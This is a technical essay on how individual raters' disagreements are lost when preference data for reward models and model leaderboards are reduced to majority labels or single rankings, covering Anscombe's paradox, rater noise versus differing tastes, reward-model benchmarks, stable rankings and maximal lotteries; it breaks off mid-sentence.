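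A Llama 3 70B reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8% on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark for reward models, compared with 66.1% for the same model trained on the original HelpSteer, which had one rater per answer. This is good evidence for the new dataset as a whole, which also had different prompts and answers. It doesn't show that filtering was harmless to minority users, since much of RewardBench consists of clear-cut choices, such as between correct and buggy code.

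HelpSteer2 used only raters in the United States and excluded non-English prompts because those raters could not be expected to judge them. HelpSteer3-Preference draws on a much wider pool of raters. But if people from different countries disagree about an answer, keeping only the three closest ratings can still remove that disagreement from the data.

### The accuracy ceiling

A scorer that matches every modal label gets 100%. It agrees with individual raters less often. If $m_i$ is the share of raters who gave item $i$ its modal label, then over $N$ items the scorer agrees with a randomly drawn rater at a rate of

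$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i$$

The modal label matches individual raters' answers at a rate equal to the average size of the majority. No scorer that gives one answer per item can do better, because the modal label is already the answer that most raters chose.

Suppose five raters judge ten items. They all agree on four, split 4–1 on three and split 3–2 on the other three. A scorer that matches the majority label on every item agrees with a random rater 82% of the time, which is the average size of the majority. A second scorer that sides with the minority on only the three closest items matches 70% of the majority labels and agrees with a random rater 76% of the time. Measuring agreement with individual raters instead of majority labels therefore shrinks the gap between the scorers from 30 points to six.

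Measuring accuracy against individual raters' opinions can change how good a system looks. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) describes a method called disagreement deconvolution, which estimates each rater's stable opinion, setting aside random slips, and compares a system's output with those opinions instead of the majority's. Reported performance fell sharply on some of the tasks tested.

The same average also shows how well one person would do if graded against the majority. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, asked two panels of five professional designers to rank images from four AI models. They put the ceiling for a single rater at 74.1%, while a small model trained on the panels' judgments reached 61.1%. The 74.1% figure is a useful comparison but not a limit, because a model that learned the panel's majority taste could match the majority more often than any one designer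 does.

Small panels make agreement look higher than it is. If a population splits evenly between two answers, at least three of any five people drawn from it will still agree, and the average majority will be about 69%. A new person would agree with the panel's label only half the time. If the population splits 60–40, a panel of five will choose the less popular answer about 32% of the time. Some majority labels therefore record a minority's preference as the only right answer because of who happened to be on the panel.

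### When most raters disagree with most labels

The ceiling is an average, and some raters can fall far below it. In the example below, five raters compare a blunt answer and a careful answer to each of three questions. A minus means the rater prefers the blunt answer, and a plus means the careful one.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | + | + | − | 1 of 3 |
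| Rater 2 | + | − | + | 1 of 3 |
| Rater 3 | − | + | + | 1 of 3 |
| Rater 4 | − | − | − | 3 of 3 |
| Rater 5 | − | − | − | 3 of 3 |
| Modal label | − | − | − | |

Suppose five raters compare a blunt answer and a careful answer to each of three questions, and the blunt answer wins 3–2 every time. If the majority's choice becomes the label, a model that always answers bluntly scores 100%, and a model that always answers carefully scores zero. But suppose three of the five raters prefer the careful answer on two of the three questions. If each rater voted for the model whose answers they preferred more often, the careful model would win 3–2.

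The philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe described this kind of result, now called Anscombe's paradox, in *On Frustration of the Majority by Fulfilment of the Majority's Will* (1976). The pattern of votes in the table also appears in Plus Magazine's *Relationships* (2004), where five people vote on whether to decorate the house, tidy the garden and buy a television. They do none of the three, although three of the five each wanted to do two.

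The paradox requires many close votes. It cannot occur if the majority averages at least three-quarters of the raters, as Wagner (1983) showed in *Anscombe's paradox and the rule of three-fourths*. For more than half the raters to disagree with more than half the labels, more than a quarter of all judgments must go against the labels, so the average majority must be below 75%. In the table it is 60%. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) extends the rule to questions of unequal importance.

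According to *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023), the paradox also cannot occur if every two voters, here raters, differ on less than about 41% of the questions. The table doesn't meet this condition, because raters 1 and 2 differ on two of the three questions.

A builder can keep the paradox out of a set with five raters per item by dropping every 3–2 split. The average majority on the remaining items is then at least 80%. But users will still ask the questions the builder dropped, and a model that learned to answer bluntly will still disappoint most of these raters on most of those questions.

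### What reward-model benchmarks count as correct

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) takes its preference labels from GPT-4 rather than from human raters. GPT-4 scored answers to real users' prompts on a five-point scale, and the researchers paired higher-scoring answers with lower-scoring ones to make more than 18,000 preference pairs. Three people compared a sample of the pairs and agreed with GPT-4 on 75.4% of those that tested helpfulness and 78.0% of those that tested harmlessness. A reward model that matched every RMB label would therefore disagree with these people on about a quarter of the sampled pairs.

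On RewardBench, Zhou and colleagues found 74.8% agreement for helpfulness and 89.1% for harmlessness. In a separate check for *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), three senior PhD students in language processing judged 50 tasks that the best reward models most often got wrong, and their majority vote matched RewardBench's label on 98%. The two checks used different tasks, and the students, having the same training, may well share a view of what makes a good answer. The majority vote also hid any 2–1 splits among them.

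Zhou and colleagues also tested whether majority voting by language models could improve the RMB benchmark. Two large models each judged every pair ten times, and the researchers gave more weight to pairs on which the 20 votes agreed. They hoped this would make the benchmark better at predicting how well a reward model picks good answers in practice, but it did not. They suspect that the weighting made the test easier. Repeated votes by two models measure how sure those models are, so the experiment doesn't show whether majority votes among people would help.

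*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) largely avoids contested items. The researchers wanted right and wrong answers instead of preferences, partly to avoid favoring some groups' preferences over others'. Most of the 1,865 items contain one correct answer and three incorrect ones. For the items on factual accuracy, GPT-4o sorted the answers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each set of four. The researchers discarded the items on which the two models disagreed, about 30%. They also excluded several categories of safety items where people dispute what a model should do, including subjective matters and unclear requests.

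Leaving out questions that annotators disagree on is fairer to minority users than giving each question its most common label, because nobody's preference counts as an error. But a developer who uses the benchmark to choose a reward model learns little about how the model will score the answers each side prefers on a disputed question.

One part of RewardBench 2, called Ties, allows for several correct answers. Its 102 items have prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one and the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the differences among the correct ones. This scoring penalizes a strong preference for red over green, but it treats the correct answers as interchangeable, whereas the tenants in the earlier example had reasons to prefer one answer to another. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves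 out the Ties items because they do not fit its method of choosing one best answer from four.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) kept people's disagreements in PPE, their benchmark from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. Its human-preference part consists of 16,038 pairs from Arena, with votes from 6,120 people. Each vote counts as the correct answer for its pair, even if most people would have voted the other way. Accuracy is the share of votes, excluding ties, that a reward model predicts. A model still scores better by siding with the majority, but it gains less than it would if the majority's choice were always the correct answer. Because each pair has only one vote, nobody can calculate the highest achievable accuracy, or tell how much of a reward model's shortfall comes from mistakes and how much from people's differing tastes.

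PPE and RewardBench 2 were both still in use in September 2026, when *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reported results on each. They can rank reward models differently. Malik and colleagues tested 17 reward models on both and found a correlation of 0.89 between the RewardBench 2 scores and the scores on PPE's human votes, where 1 would be a perfect match. But three of the 17 had been made deliberately bad by training on reversed preferences. Among the other 14, the correlation calculated from the published scores is only about 0.46. Those 14 scored between 50 and 73 on RewardBench 2 and between 59 and 64 on the human votes.

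## When disagreement is error and when it is a difference in preference

Majority labels are easiest to defend when raters are fallible judges of one right answer. If one of two answers is better, and each of five raters independently has a 60% chance of picking it, the majority will pick it 68% of the time. With 25 raters the figure rises to 85%, and with 101 to about 98%. When the majority is right, the outvoted raters have made mistakes, and the builder can discard their votes without making any user worse off.

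Suppose that 60% of people want the blunt answer, 40% want the careful one, and nobody makes mistakes. A panel of five still chooses the blunt answer by majority vote 68% of the time, because the arithmetic is the same as when raters make mistakes. But here the outvoted raters have reported their own preferences accurately, and a bigger panel makes the label more likely to leave those preferences out.

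Developers who train reward models usually assume that raters are fallible judges, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026).

### Asking the same person twice

A 60–40 split fits both accounts, as with the two groups of tenants in the earlier example, and under both, two raters agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The accounts differ in how often raters repeat their first choice when they see the same pair again. If the votes are noise, they make the same choice 52% of the time, the same rate at which they agree with other raters. If tastes are fixed, raters always make the same choice. Most real groups probably lie in between, as in the last row below.

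| What raters want | Vote split | Two different raters agree | A rater repeats their own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wants the blunt answer but picks it only 60% of the time | 60–40 | 52% | 52% |
| 60% want the blunt answer, 40% the careful one, and nobody slips | 60–40 | 52% | 100% |
| Two-thirds want the blunt answer, one-third the careful one, and everyone slips one time in five | 60–40 | 52% | 68% |

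If raters slip at a rate of $e$, they repeat their choice at a rate of $(1-e)^2 + e^2$.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember facts about their users, includes a small test of this kind. Ten people compared 75 pairs of answers to their own past queries, then compared them again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had first called it slightly better. By the formula, 68% corresponds to a mistake one time in five, although some people may only have switched to "about the same".

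Slips are therefore too common to ignore. But the test doesn't measure how much tastes differ, because each participant judged answers about their own life and nobody else judged the same pairs. If everyone wanted the same answer and picked it 80% of the time, raters would agree with themselves 68% of the time, and with each other just as often. The evidence that tastes differ is how much more often raters agree with themselves than with each other, so a builder has to measure both rates.

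Repeat ratings also can't distinguish a taste from a lasting mistake, because a rater who overlooks the same bug twice is still consistent. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators labeled whether one sentence follows from another, then re-checked their own labels and found errors of their own on 188 of 500 items. The researchers had picked items on which earlier annotators disagreed, so the share would probably be lower in an ordinary set.

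A builder without repeat ratings can look for patterns in each rater's dissent. In a case study, *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found that stable differences between annotators explained disagreement better than random error did. The number of dissenters also helps distinguish preference from error. If five raters all want the same answer and each independently makes a mistake one time in ten, exactly one will dissent on about 33% of items, and two or more will dissent on about 8%.

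### Ten causes of disagreement

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines the reasons for disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. It uses the individual ratings, previously public only in aggregated form, and includes the HelpSteer2 samples that NVIDIA's filter had removed.

The researchers called a pair contested if raters disagreed about which answer was better, unless every rater had at most a slight preference. About 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were contested. The researchers read 100 contested pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then tested the list on 50 more pairs from each dataset.

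| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
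| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160% because a pair can have several causes. With samples this small, some figures could be off by ten points.

Errors contributed to the disagreement in 14% of MultiPref's contested pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's. Multiplying these figures by each dataset's share of contested pairs gives between 5% and 6% of all pairs in each. Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other was 53, and sensible people could choose either.

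Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual tastes rather than mistakes, but their evidence does not support so strong a claim. Their error category covers mistakes in the models' answers, which raters may miss or weigh differently, but not careless clicks by raters. They inferred the causes of disagreement from the texts without asking the raters. Almost any two answers differ in length, and because the researchers didn't code the pairs on which raters agreed, we can't tell whether length differences are more common among contested pairs.

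The contested shares also don't show whether raters made mistakes or had different preferences. If all four raters of each MultiPref pair wanted the same answer but each slipped one time in five, they would fail to be unanimous on 59% of pairs, more than the 39% that were contested. The comparison is rough, because the slip rate comes from ten people on a different task and Zhang and colleagues left out the mildest disagreements. The list does establish that reasonable grounds for disagreement are common, and a builder who treats every dissent as a mistake is making an assumption that nobody has checked.

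### Clear winners on contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward models' predictions reflect disagreement among raters. They trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on MultiPref's majority labels. On pairs where no rater had gone against the majority, the model gave the answer it scored higher an average 78.6% chance of being preferred. That average was 79.8% on contested pairs and 82.0% on pairs where raters had strong preferences on both sides.

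Training on every individual rating lowered the model's confidence on both kinds of pair, to 66.9% on agreed pairs and 66.3% on contested ones, so it still didn't distinguish them. If a builder took one pair of each kind and guessed that the one with closer scores was contested, the guess would be right slightly less than half the time.

The researchers did better with a model that predicts both the average and the spread of scores for each answer. On MultiPref, it ranked the contested pair as more divisive about 62% of the time and predicted raters' choices as accurately as the standard model. The model is useful for finding pairs that need more raters, but it is too unreliable to replace them.

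An LLM judge using Arena-Hard's instructions was just as decisive, naming a winner on 73.8% of contested MultiPref pairs and 73.1% of agreed ones. It did call more ties on pairs that most raters had considered tied, so it could detect answers of similar quality. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner somewhat less often on contested pairs (57.3%) than on agreed ones (64.6%).

The judge also consistently favored certain kinds of answers. When raters disagreed about whether a model should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Among refusals, it preferred those that offered an alternative to those that only said no. On ambiguous prompts, a judge scoring one answer at a time gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several possible meanings, and 6.94 to answers that asked the user to clarify. The careful reply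 to the tenant could therefore lose points for asking about the lease.

To see whether this affects a real benchmark, Zhang and colleagues examined the 50 prompts that their model rated most divisive in WildBench, which uses an LLM to judge answers to real users' requests. In 21 of them, the answers differed over whether to comply, and the judge favored the complying answer every time. In six others, one model asked for clarification, and the judge favored the other answer in five. The sample is small, and some of the refusals may have been unhelpful. Still, a model designed to check what the user means would lose points on this benchmark for a defensible choice.

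Zhang and colleagues recommend restricting general benchmarks to prompts on which people agree. This removes the penalty but reduces coverage, just as RewardBench 2's exclusion of disputed items does.

Models trained to reason may be worse at anticipating disagreement. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared how well DeepSeek-R1 models and ordinary chat models built on the same base models predicted how raters would split on items from five datasets, including HelpSteer2. On the items with the most disagreement, the reasoning model came closer to the real split in only 18% of comparisons. This may be because its training rewarded it for finding single correct answers. These models date from early 2025, so newer ones could do better.

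### Ratings without a preference behind them

The opposite worry is that people give ratings when they have no real preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) raises this worry about reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training models on human judgments. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion on, and that their answers can change from one occasion to the next.

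Ghafouri and colleagues analyzed PRISM, in which people from many countries scored chatbots' answers, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were. They counted a rater as inconsistent on a pair of similar prompts if the rater's scores for the two were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The median rater was inconsistent on 56% of pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

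The PRISM figure overstates the problem, because similar prompts can receive different answers, which may deserve different scores. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in the main analysis, only 44 had the same prompt, answer and model. The share of inconsistent pairs also depends on which pairs the researchers include. In the main analysis, 20% of 683 pairs were inconsistent, compared with 55% of about 44,000 in a later check.

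The 44 identical cases are harder to explain away. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87, then rated the same answer at 54. The researchers attributed 25 of the cases to raters having no preference and 14 to raters forming one on the spot, based on what they happened to notice. Because the researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, the proportions don't show how common either problem is among ratings in general.

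Rewording a prompt also changed some people's scores. PluriHarms contains three pairs of prompts that make the same request in different words. In 70.8% of cases, a person's two scores were within 15 points of each other, but in 16.7% they were more than 30 points apart. One person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two versions of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

Removing inconsistent raters can change the labels. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out the raters they considered most inconsistent, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The half of the raters they classed as more consistent gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half.

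However, the researchers decided whom to remove without using repeat ratings, by comparing how much each person's scores varied within a topic, such as privacy, with how much they varied across random selections of prompts. By this measure, a person who carefully separates harmless privacy requests from dangerous ones can look less consistent than someone who finds them all equally harmful, so the filter may have removed some of the more attentive raters. In a simulation with panels of five, using only the more consistent half of raters changed the label on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. These counts don't show which labels were better, and the researchers leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

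Like the rules that exclude unusual raters from HelpSteer2 and Arena, this filter can remove opinions along with noise. Here it would have removed people who tended to see less harm. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a builder who checked only whether the remaining raters were demographically balanced would probably have missed their removal.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people often have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. The three-day test is consistent with this, since strong preferences were more repeatable than slight ones. A builder who can collect only a few repeat ratings could start with contested pairs where someone expressed a strong preference, because those are most likely to reveal a lasting difference in taste.

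### What a tie means

A pooled result near 50% may conceal two groups with opposite tastes. When one voter declares a tie, however, that voter favors neither answer.

*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied three sets of Arena battles, in which 30% to 40% of votes were draws. Rating systems usually treat a draw as evidence that two models are equally strong and move their scores closer together. When the researchers ignored draws in updating the scores, predictions of the next battles, including draws, became 0.5% to 3% more accurate in relative terms, depending on the rating system. Ignoring the same number of votes at random made almost no difference.

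They then had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The difference in strength between the two models had little effect on how often they drew. A draw therefore often means that the question was easy and both models got it right. The most subjective prompts produced fewer draws than average, so voters tend to choose one answer over the other when tastes differ.

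Raters also disagree about when a difference is large enough to matter. In a test for *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of answers. In 63% of the cases where two of them differed, one called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they usually picked the same one. Counting every mismatch as a conflict of preferences will overstate how divided people are.

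Forcing people to choose one answer can make it seem that only one is acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians whether each of three answers to a prompt was acceptable. On 79% of 107 prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to at least two of the three people who judged them. This mostly reflects how readily the participants accepted answers. They accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had done so at random, the result would have been the same on about 80% of prompts. But their readiness to accept answers still matters, because a label that names one winner implies that the other answers failed.

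### Which items can have a single label

A single label makes sense when one answer contains a factual error and the other doesn't, but a majority vote may be the wrong way to choose that label. If the error is so subtle that each rater has only a 40% chance of choosing correctly, the majority of a five-rater panel will be right 32% of the time, and a larger panel will do worse. The builder needs one person who can check the facts. In one HelpSteer2 example, two answers to a question about number theory each recommended an algorithm designed for a different problem, so a vote could only have picked the less misleading one.

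Some factual questions also have more than one defensible answer. Chua and colleagues give the example of Malaysia's independence, which people may date to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. The builder can make the question more specific or accept both dates.

Length, format and tone rarely justify a single label. A beginner and a physicist will want different explanations of Schrödinger's cat, and neither is wrong. For such items, the builder should keep the individual votes or state in the prompt who is asking. An item's subject alone is a poor guide to whether disagreement about it reflects preference. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) measures how much experts agreed on which of two research reports was better. On a scale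 where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.50 on law and 0.48 on science, compared with 0.37 on daily life and 0.35 on the arts. Experts agreed more where facts are easier to check, but even on law they were far from unanimous.

Raters disagree on safety items partly because they must guess what the user intends. One MultiPref prompt asks for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government, a request that could come from a game designer or from someone trying to get around a refusal. Raters may also disagree about how likely harm is and how much inconvenience is worth accepting to prevent it. When both answers refuse, raters may disagree about whether one sounds preachy. More information about the user could settle what the user intends, but not how cautious a model should be.

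The person harmed may also be someone other than the user or the raters. If 60 of 100 raters consider an answer safe and 40 think it could get somebody hurt, the modal label is "safe", but the vote doesn't change how dangerous the answer is. A builder could instead adopt an explicit policy, such as requiring a refusal whenever any rater sees a serious risk, and grade models against that. Careless ratings matter more under such a policy. If each of five raters independently sees danger in 5% of harmless answers, the policy will reject about 23% of them.

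## What a single ranking of models cannot show

Two very different groups of people can produce the same Bradley–Terry ranking, just as two very different groups of tenants produced the same pooled score in the earlier example. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models, a to f.

In the split population, 60% of users rank the models from a to f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse order. In the mixed population, ten equally large groups each have their own ranking. Half of these users like a best, 30% like b best and 20% like c best, but all of them rank f fourth.

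In both populations, the model with the earlier letter wins each of the 15 head-to-head contests 60–40. On average, a wins 60% of its battles, b 56%, c 52%, d 48%, e 44% and f 40%. A Bradley–Terry fit therefore ranks the models from a to f in both cases, with about 23 points between neighbors.

Suppose users try the top three models and keep the one they like best. Everyone in the mixed population finds their favorite, but 40% of users in the split population find only the three models they like least. Collecting more votes of the same kind would not reveal this difference, because the two populations would still produce the same tallies.

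The scores don't fit either population well. They imply that a should beat b 53% of the time and f 66%, but a beats each of them 60% of the time. An analyst might notice the poor fit, but it is equally poor for both populations, so it doesn't show which one cast the votes.

Two votes from each person would distinguish the split population from the mixed one. If every user compares a with b and then b with c, 60% of the split population will choose a and then b, but only 30% of the mixed population will.

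### Local stability

Haghtalab and colleagues test rankings for a property called local stability, which comes from research on electing committees. They treat the top $k$ models as a committee with $k$ seats. The committee is locally stable if, for every model $x$ outside it,

$$\Pr(\text{a user prefers } x \text{ to all } k \text{ members}) \le \frac{1}{k}$$

The idea is that a group making up more than $1/k$ of users is large enough to deserve one of the $k$ seats on the committee. If its members all prefer the same excluded model to every model on the committee, they have a fair complaint.

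In the split population, 40% of users prefer f to each of a, b and c. This exceeds the one-third limit for three seats, so the top three fail. The problem gets worse further down the list.

| Top of the ranking | Users who prefer f to all of them | Limit | Locally stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 40% | 100% | Yes |
| a, b | 40% | 50% | Yes |
| a, b, c | 40% | 33.3% | No |
| a, b, c, d | 40% | 25% | No |
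| a, b, c, d, e | 40% | 20% | No |

The same ranking passes at every length in the mixed population, where nobody prefers f to all of the top three.

Moving f up to second place would solve the problem in the split population, since everyone's favorite would then be in the top two. But the 60% who like a best would see their least favorite model ranked second. The test also doesn't restrict which model ranks first, because the limit for a single seat is 100%. Local stability therefore only helps people willing to try several models from the top of the list.

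### Building a stable ranking

Haghtalab and colleagues choose a committee by adapting a method that Jiang, Munagala and Wang published in 2020. The method fills about half of the $k$ seats with models that together suit many users. It then sets aside the users who are well served and fills about half of the remaining seats for everyone else, repeating this step until every seat is filled.

The method first finds a lottery over small committees of models in which no outside model has too much support against a drawn committee. It then picks one of these committees. A user counts as well served if, in at least about a quarter of draws from the lottery, the best model for that user in the chosen committee is as good as the best one in the drawn committee.

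The proof adds up the users who might still prefer some outside model to the whole committee. In the first round, they make up at most $8/k$ of all users. In each later round, the number of users still to be served falls to about a quarter, while the number of new seats falls only to a half, so the bound halves each time:

$$\frac{8}{k}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4} + \cdots\right) = \frac{16}{k}$$

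The guarantee is therefore 16 times weaker than local stability, and slightly weaker than that once sampling error is included. For a top ten, the limit on the share of users who prefer an excluded model is 160%, which rules nothing out. To get a full ranking, the researchers choose committees of one, two, four, eight and so on, and list their members in that order. This multiplies the factor by four, to 64, so the proof guarantees nothing about the first 64 places.

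The practical case for the method therefore rests on experiments. The researchers could not run it on Arena's existing votes, because it has to choose which models each user compares next. Instead, they simulated users from a public set of about 140,000 Arena votes. They took the top 20 models, fitted a separate ranking for each of the 20 largest prompt categories, and generated users whose rankings varied around those rankings.

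When the simulated users stayed close to their category's ranking, the pooled Bradley–Terry ranking failed the test for the top four and the top five. More than a quarter of users preferred some excluded model to all of the top four. When users varied more, the ranking failed only for the top five, and when they varied more still, it passed at every length. The new method's rankings passed at every length, as did those from a simpler version that adds one model at a time. The simpler version lacks a strong guarantee but did slightly better.

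This is modest evidence against Arena's ranking, which failed at only one or two lengths. Each simulated user also has the tastes of a single category, whereas a real person may want help with both code and a condolence letter. The simulation shows that the best models differ from task to task, so a single ranking could poorly serve some people who mostly use models for one task.

### Lotteries over models

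Another approach keeps the pooled votes but doesn't force the models into a single order. It starts from a table of win margins, where a model's margin against another is the share of their battles it wins minus the share it loses. An 80–20 win is a margin of +0.6. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three models and two groups of users.

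| Contest | Margin among English speakers | Margin among Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 against model 2 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Model 2 against model 3 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Model 1 against model 3 | +0.6 | −0.6 |

English speakers prefer model 1 to both of the others. Among Spanish speakers, model 1 beats model 2, model 2 beats model 3, and model 3 beats model 1, each by 80–20. Any ranking therefore places some model above one that Spanish speakers prefer to it. A Bradley–Terry fit to their votes would give all three models the same score, since each wins half of its battles on average.

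A maximal lottery gives each model a probability, chosen so that a model drawn at random wins at least half the time, on average, against any opponent. If $p_i$ is the probability of model $i$ and $M_{ij}$ is its margin against model $j$, the requirement is

$$\sum_i p_i M_{ij} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every model } j$$

The lottery puts all its weight on model 1 for the English speakers and gives each model one-third for the Spanish speakers. An operator could use these probabilities to pick a model for each user, or publish the models with positive weight as a top tier.

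At least one such lottery always exists. Exact copies of a model divide that model's share among themselves, so a company can't use them to change the other models' shares. Halpern and colleagues point out that near copies can still affect the result.

Maximal lotteries don't protect the 40% in the split population. Model a beats every other model 60–40, so it gets all the weight. It also gets all the weight in the mixed population, because the lottery depends only on the pooled margins, which are the same in both populations.

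The weights can also change abruptly when the mix of voters changes slightly. Suppose a builder pools the votes of the English and Spanish speakers in the table. If 51% of the votes come from English speakers, model 1 gets all the weight. If 49% do, models 1 and 3 get almost half each, so model 3 joins the top tier.

### Counting the worst-off group

Khalaf and colleagues deal with this by keeping a separate table of margins for each group. Their robust lottery maximizes the win rate it can guarantee against any opponent, even if the mix of groups changes by up to a limit the builder sets. If the limit is zero, this is the ordinary maximal lottery for the pooled votes, while the widest limit allows any mix, including one made up entirely of the worst-off group.

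In the example, full protection gives model 1 two-thirds of the weight and model 2 one-third. This lottery wins at least 40% of the time against any model in either language. Model 1 alone would win only 20% of its battles against model 3 among Spanish speakers. No lottery can guarantee more than 50%, since its opponent could be an identical lottery.

A robust lottery limits how badly any group can do, but it does not necessarily give each group its favorite. The lottery here gives model 3 no weight, although Spanish speakers prefer it to model 1. It gives model 2 weight because model 2 beats model 3.

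The researchers applied the method to Arena votes from April to July 2025, covering 23 models and the four most common prompt languages. On the pooled votes, the maximal lottery put all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the worst-off language determined the result, Gemini 2.5 Pro shared the weight with DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.

The analysis also covered three other datasets. HUMAINE records voters' ethnic group and politics, and Search Arena compares models that search the web. Open LLM uses standard tests with right answers, so a model wins when it answers correctly and its opponent doesn't.

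| Dataset | How the votes are grouped | Votes in the largest group | Votes in the smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Language of the prompt | 26,172 (English) | 2,565 (Chinese) |
| HUMAINE | Voter's ethnic group | 14,266 | 1,392 |
| Search Arena | Language of the prompt | 12,849 (English) | 637 (German) |
| Open LLM | Benchmark | 226,540 (MMLU) | 19,303 (CommonsenseQA) |

Khalaf and colleagues report that, across leaderboards, stronger protection raised the worst-off group's win rate on votes held back for testing, while the best-served groups lost a little. On Arena, without protection, the lottery's win rate was about six points higher on the votes used to build it than on the held-back votes. With full protection, the gap was about two points. Spreading the weight over several models thus made the result depend less on chance patterns in the votes.

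The evidence that particular models appeal to different language groups is weaker. The researchers highlight the five pairs of models on which languages disagreed most. In one, voters writing in English favored Claude Opus 4 over Gemini 2.0 Flash, while those writing in Chinese, Polish and Russian favored Flash. But that comparison rests on 86 votes, five of them in Chinese. If two models were equally good in every language, the other three languages would all lean the opposite way from English by chance about one time in eight. Some splits like this are therefore to be expected among 253 pairs.

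### Votes and average benefit

All these methods use votes, which record what people prefer but not how much they care. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students in the United States. A chatbot trained on users' votes learns to mention the grant less often, which harms the students who need it.

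Suppose including the information lowers the benefit by one point for 80% of the students, because it wastes their time, and raises it by 50 points for the other 20%. The average benefit would rise by 9.2 points per student, yet the answer that leaves the information out wins 80–20.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry fit still follows the Borda count when voters differ in ways the data do not record. At the best fit, the average win rate that the model predicts for each answer equals the one it actually had:

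$$\text{average win rate of } y = \text{average over } z \text{ of } \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_y - s_z)}}$$

Here $s_y$ is the strength of answer $y$, and $z$ stands for the answers it is compared with. The right-hand side rises as $s_y$ rises, so an answer with a higher average win rate must have a higher strength. Halpern and colleagues trace this equation to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. They add that if a builder replaces the votes on each pair with the majority's choice, the fit instead ranks answers by how many opponents they beat, a method known as the Copeland rule.

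The Borda order matches the order of average benefit when people's opinions vary in the same way around every answer. The two orders can differ when an answer matters a great deal to a few people, as in the Pell Grant case, and even when the majority prefers the more beneficial answer in every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no other method can always recover the order of average benefit from comparisons alone, however many votes are collected.

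A system that gave more weight to stronger preferences could end up serving whichever small group had the most extreme ones, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. Equal votes at least prevent a few people from outweighing everyone else by having, or claiming to have, stronger preferences.

### How much average benefit a ranking can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how large the loss can be. It defines distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average benefit that any choice could give users to the average benefit of what a voting rule chooses. With a distortion of 2, users could get half the average benefit that the best choice would have given them.

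They assume that each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each user, and that users vote according to their own Bradley–Terry model. A number $\beta$ measures how reliably people vote for the answer that is worth more to them. If each user votes only once, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

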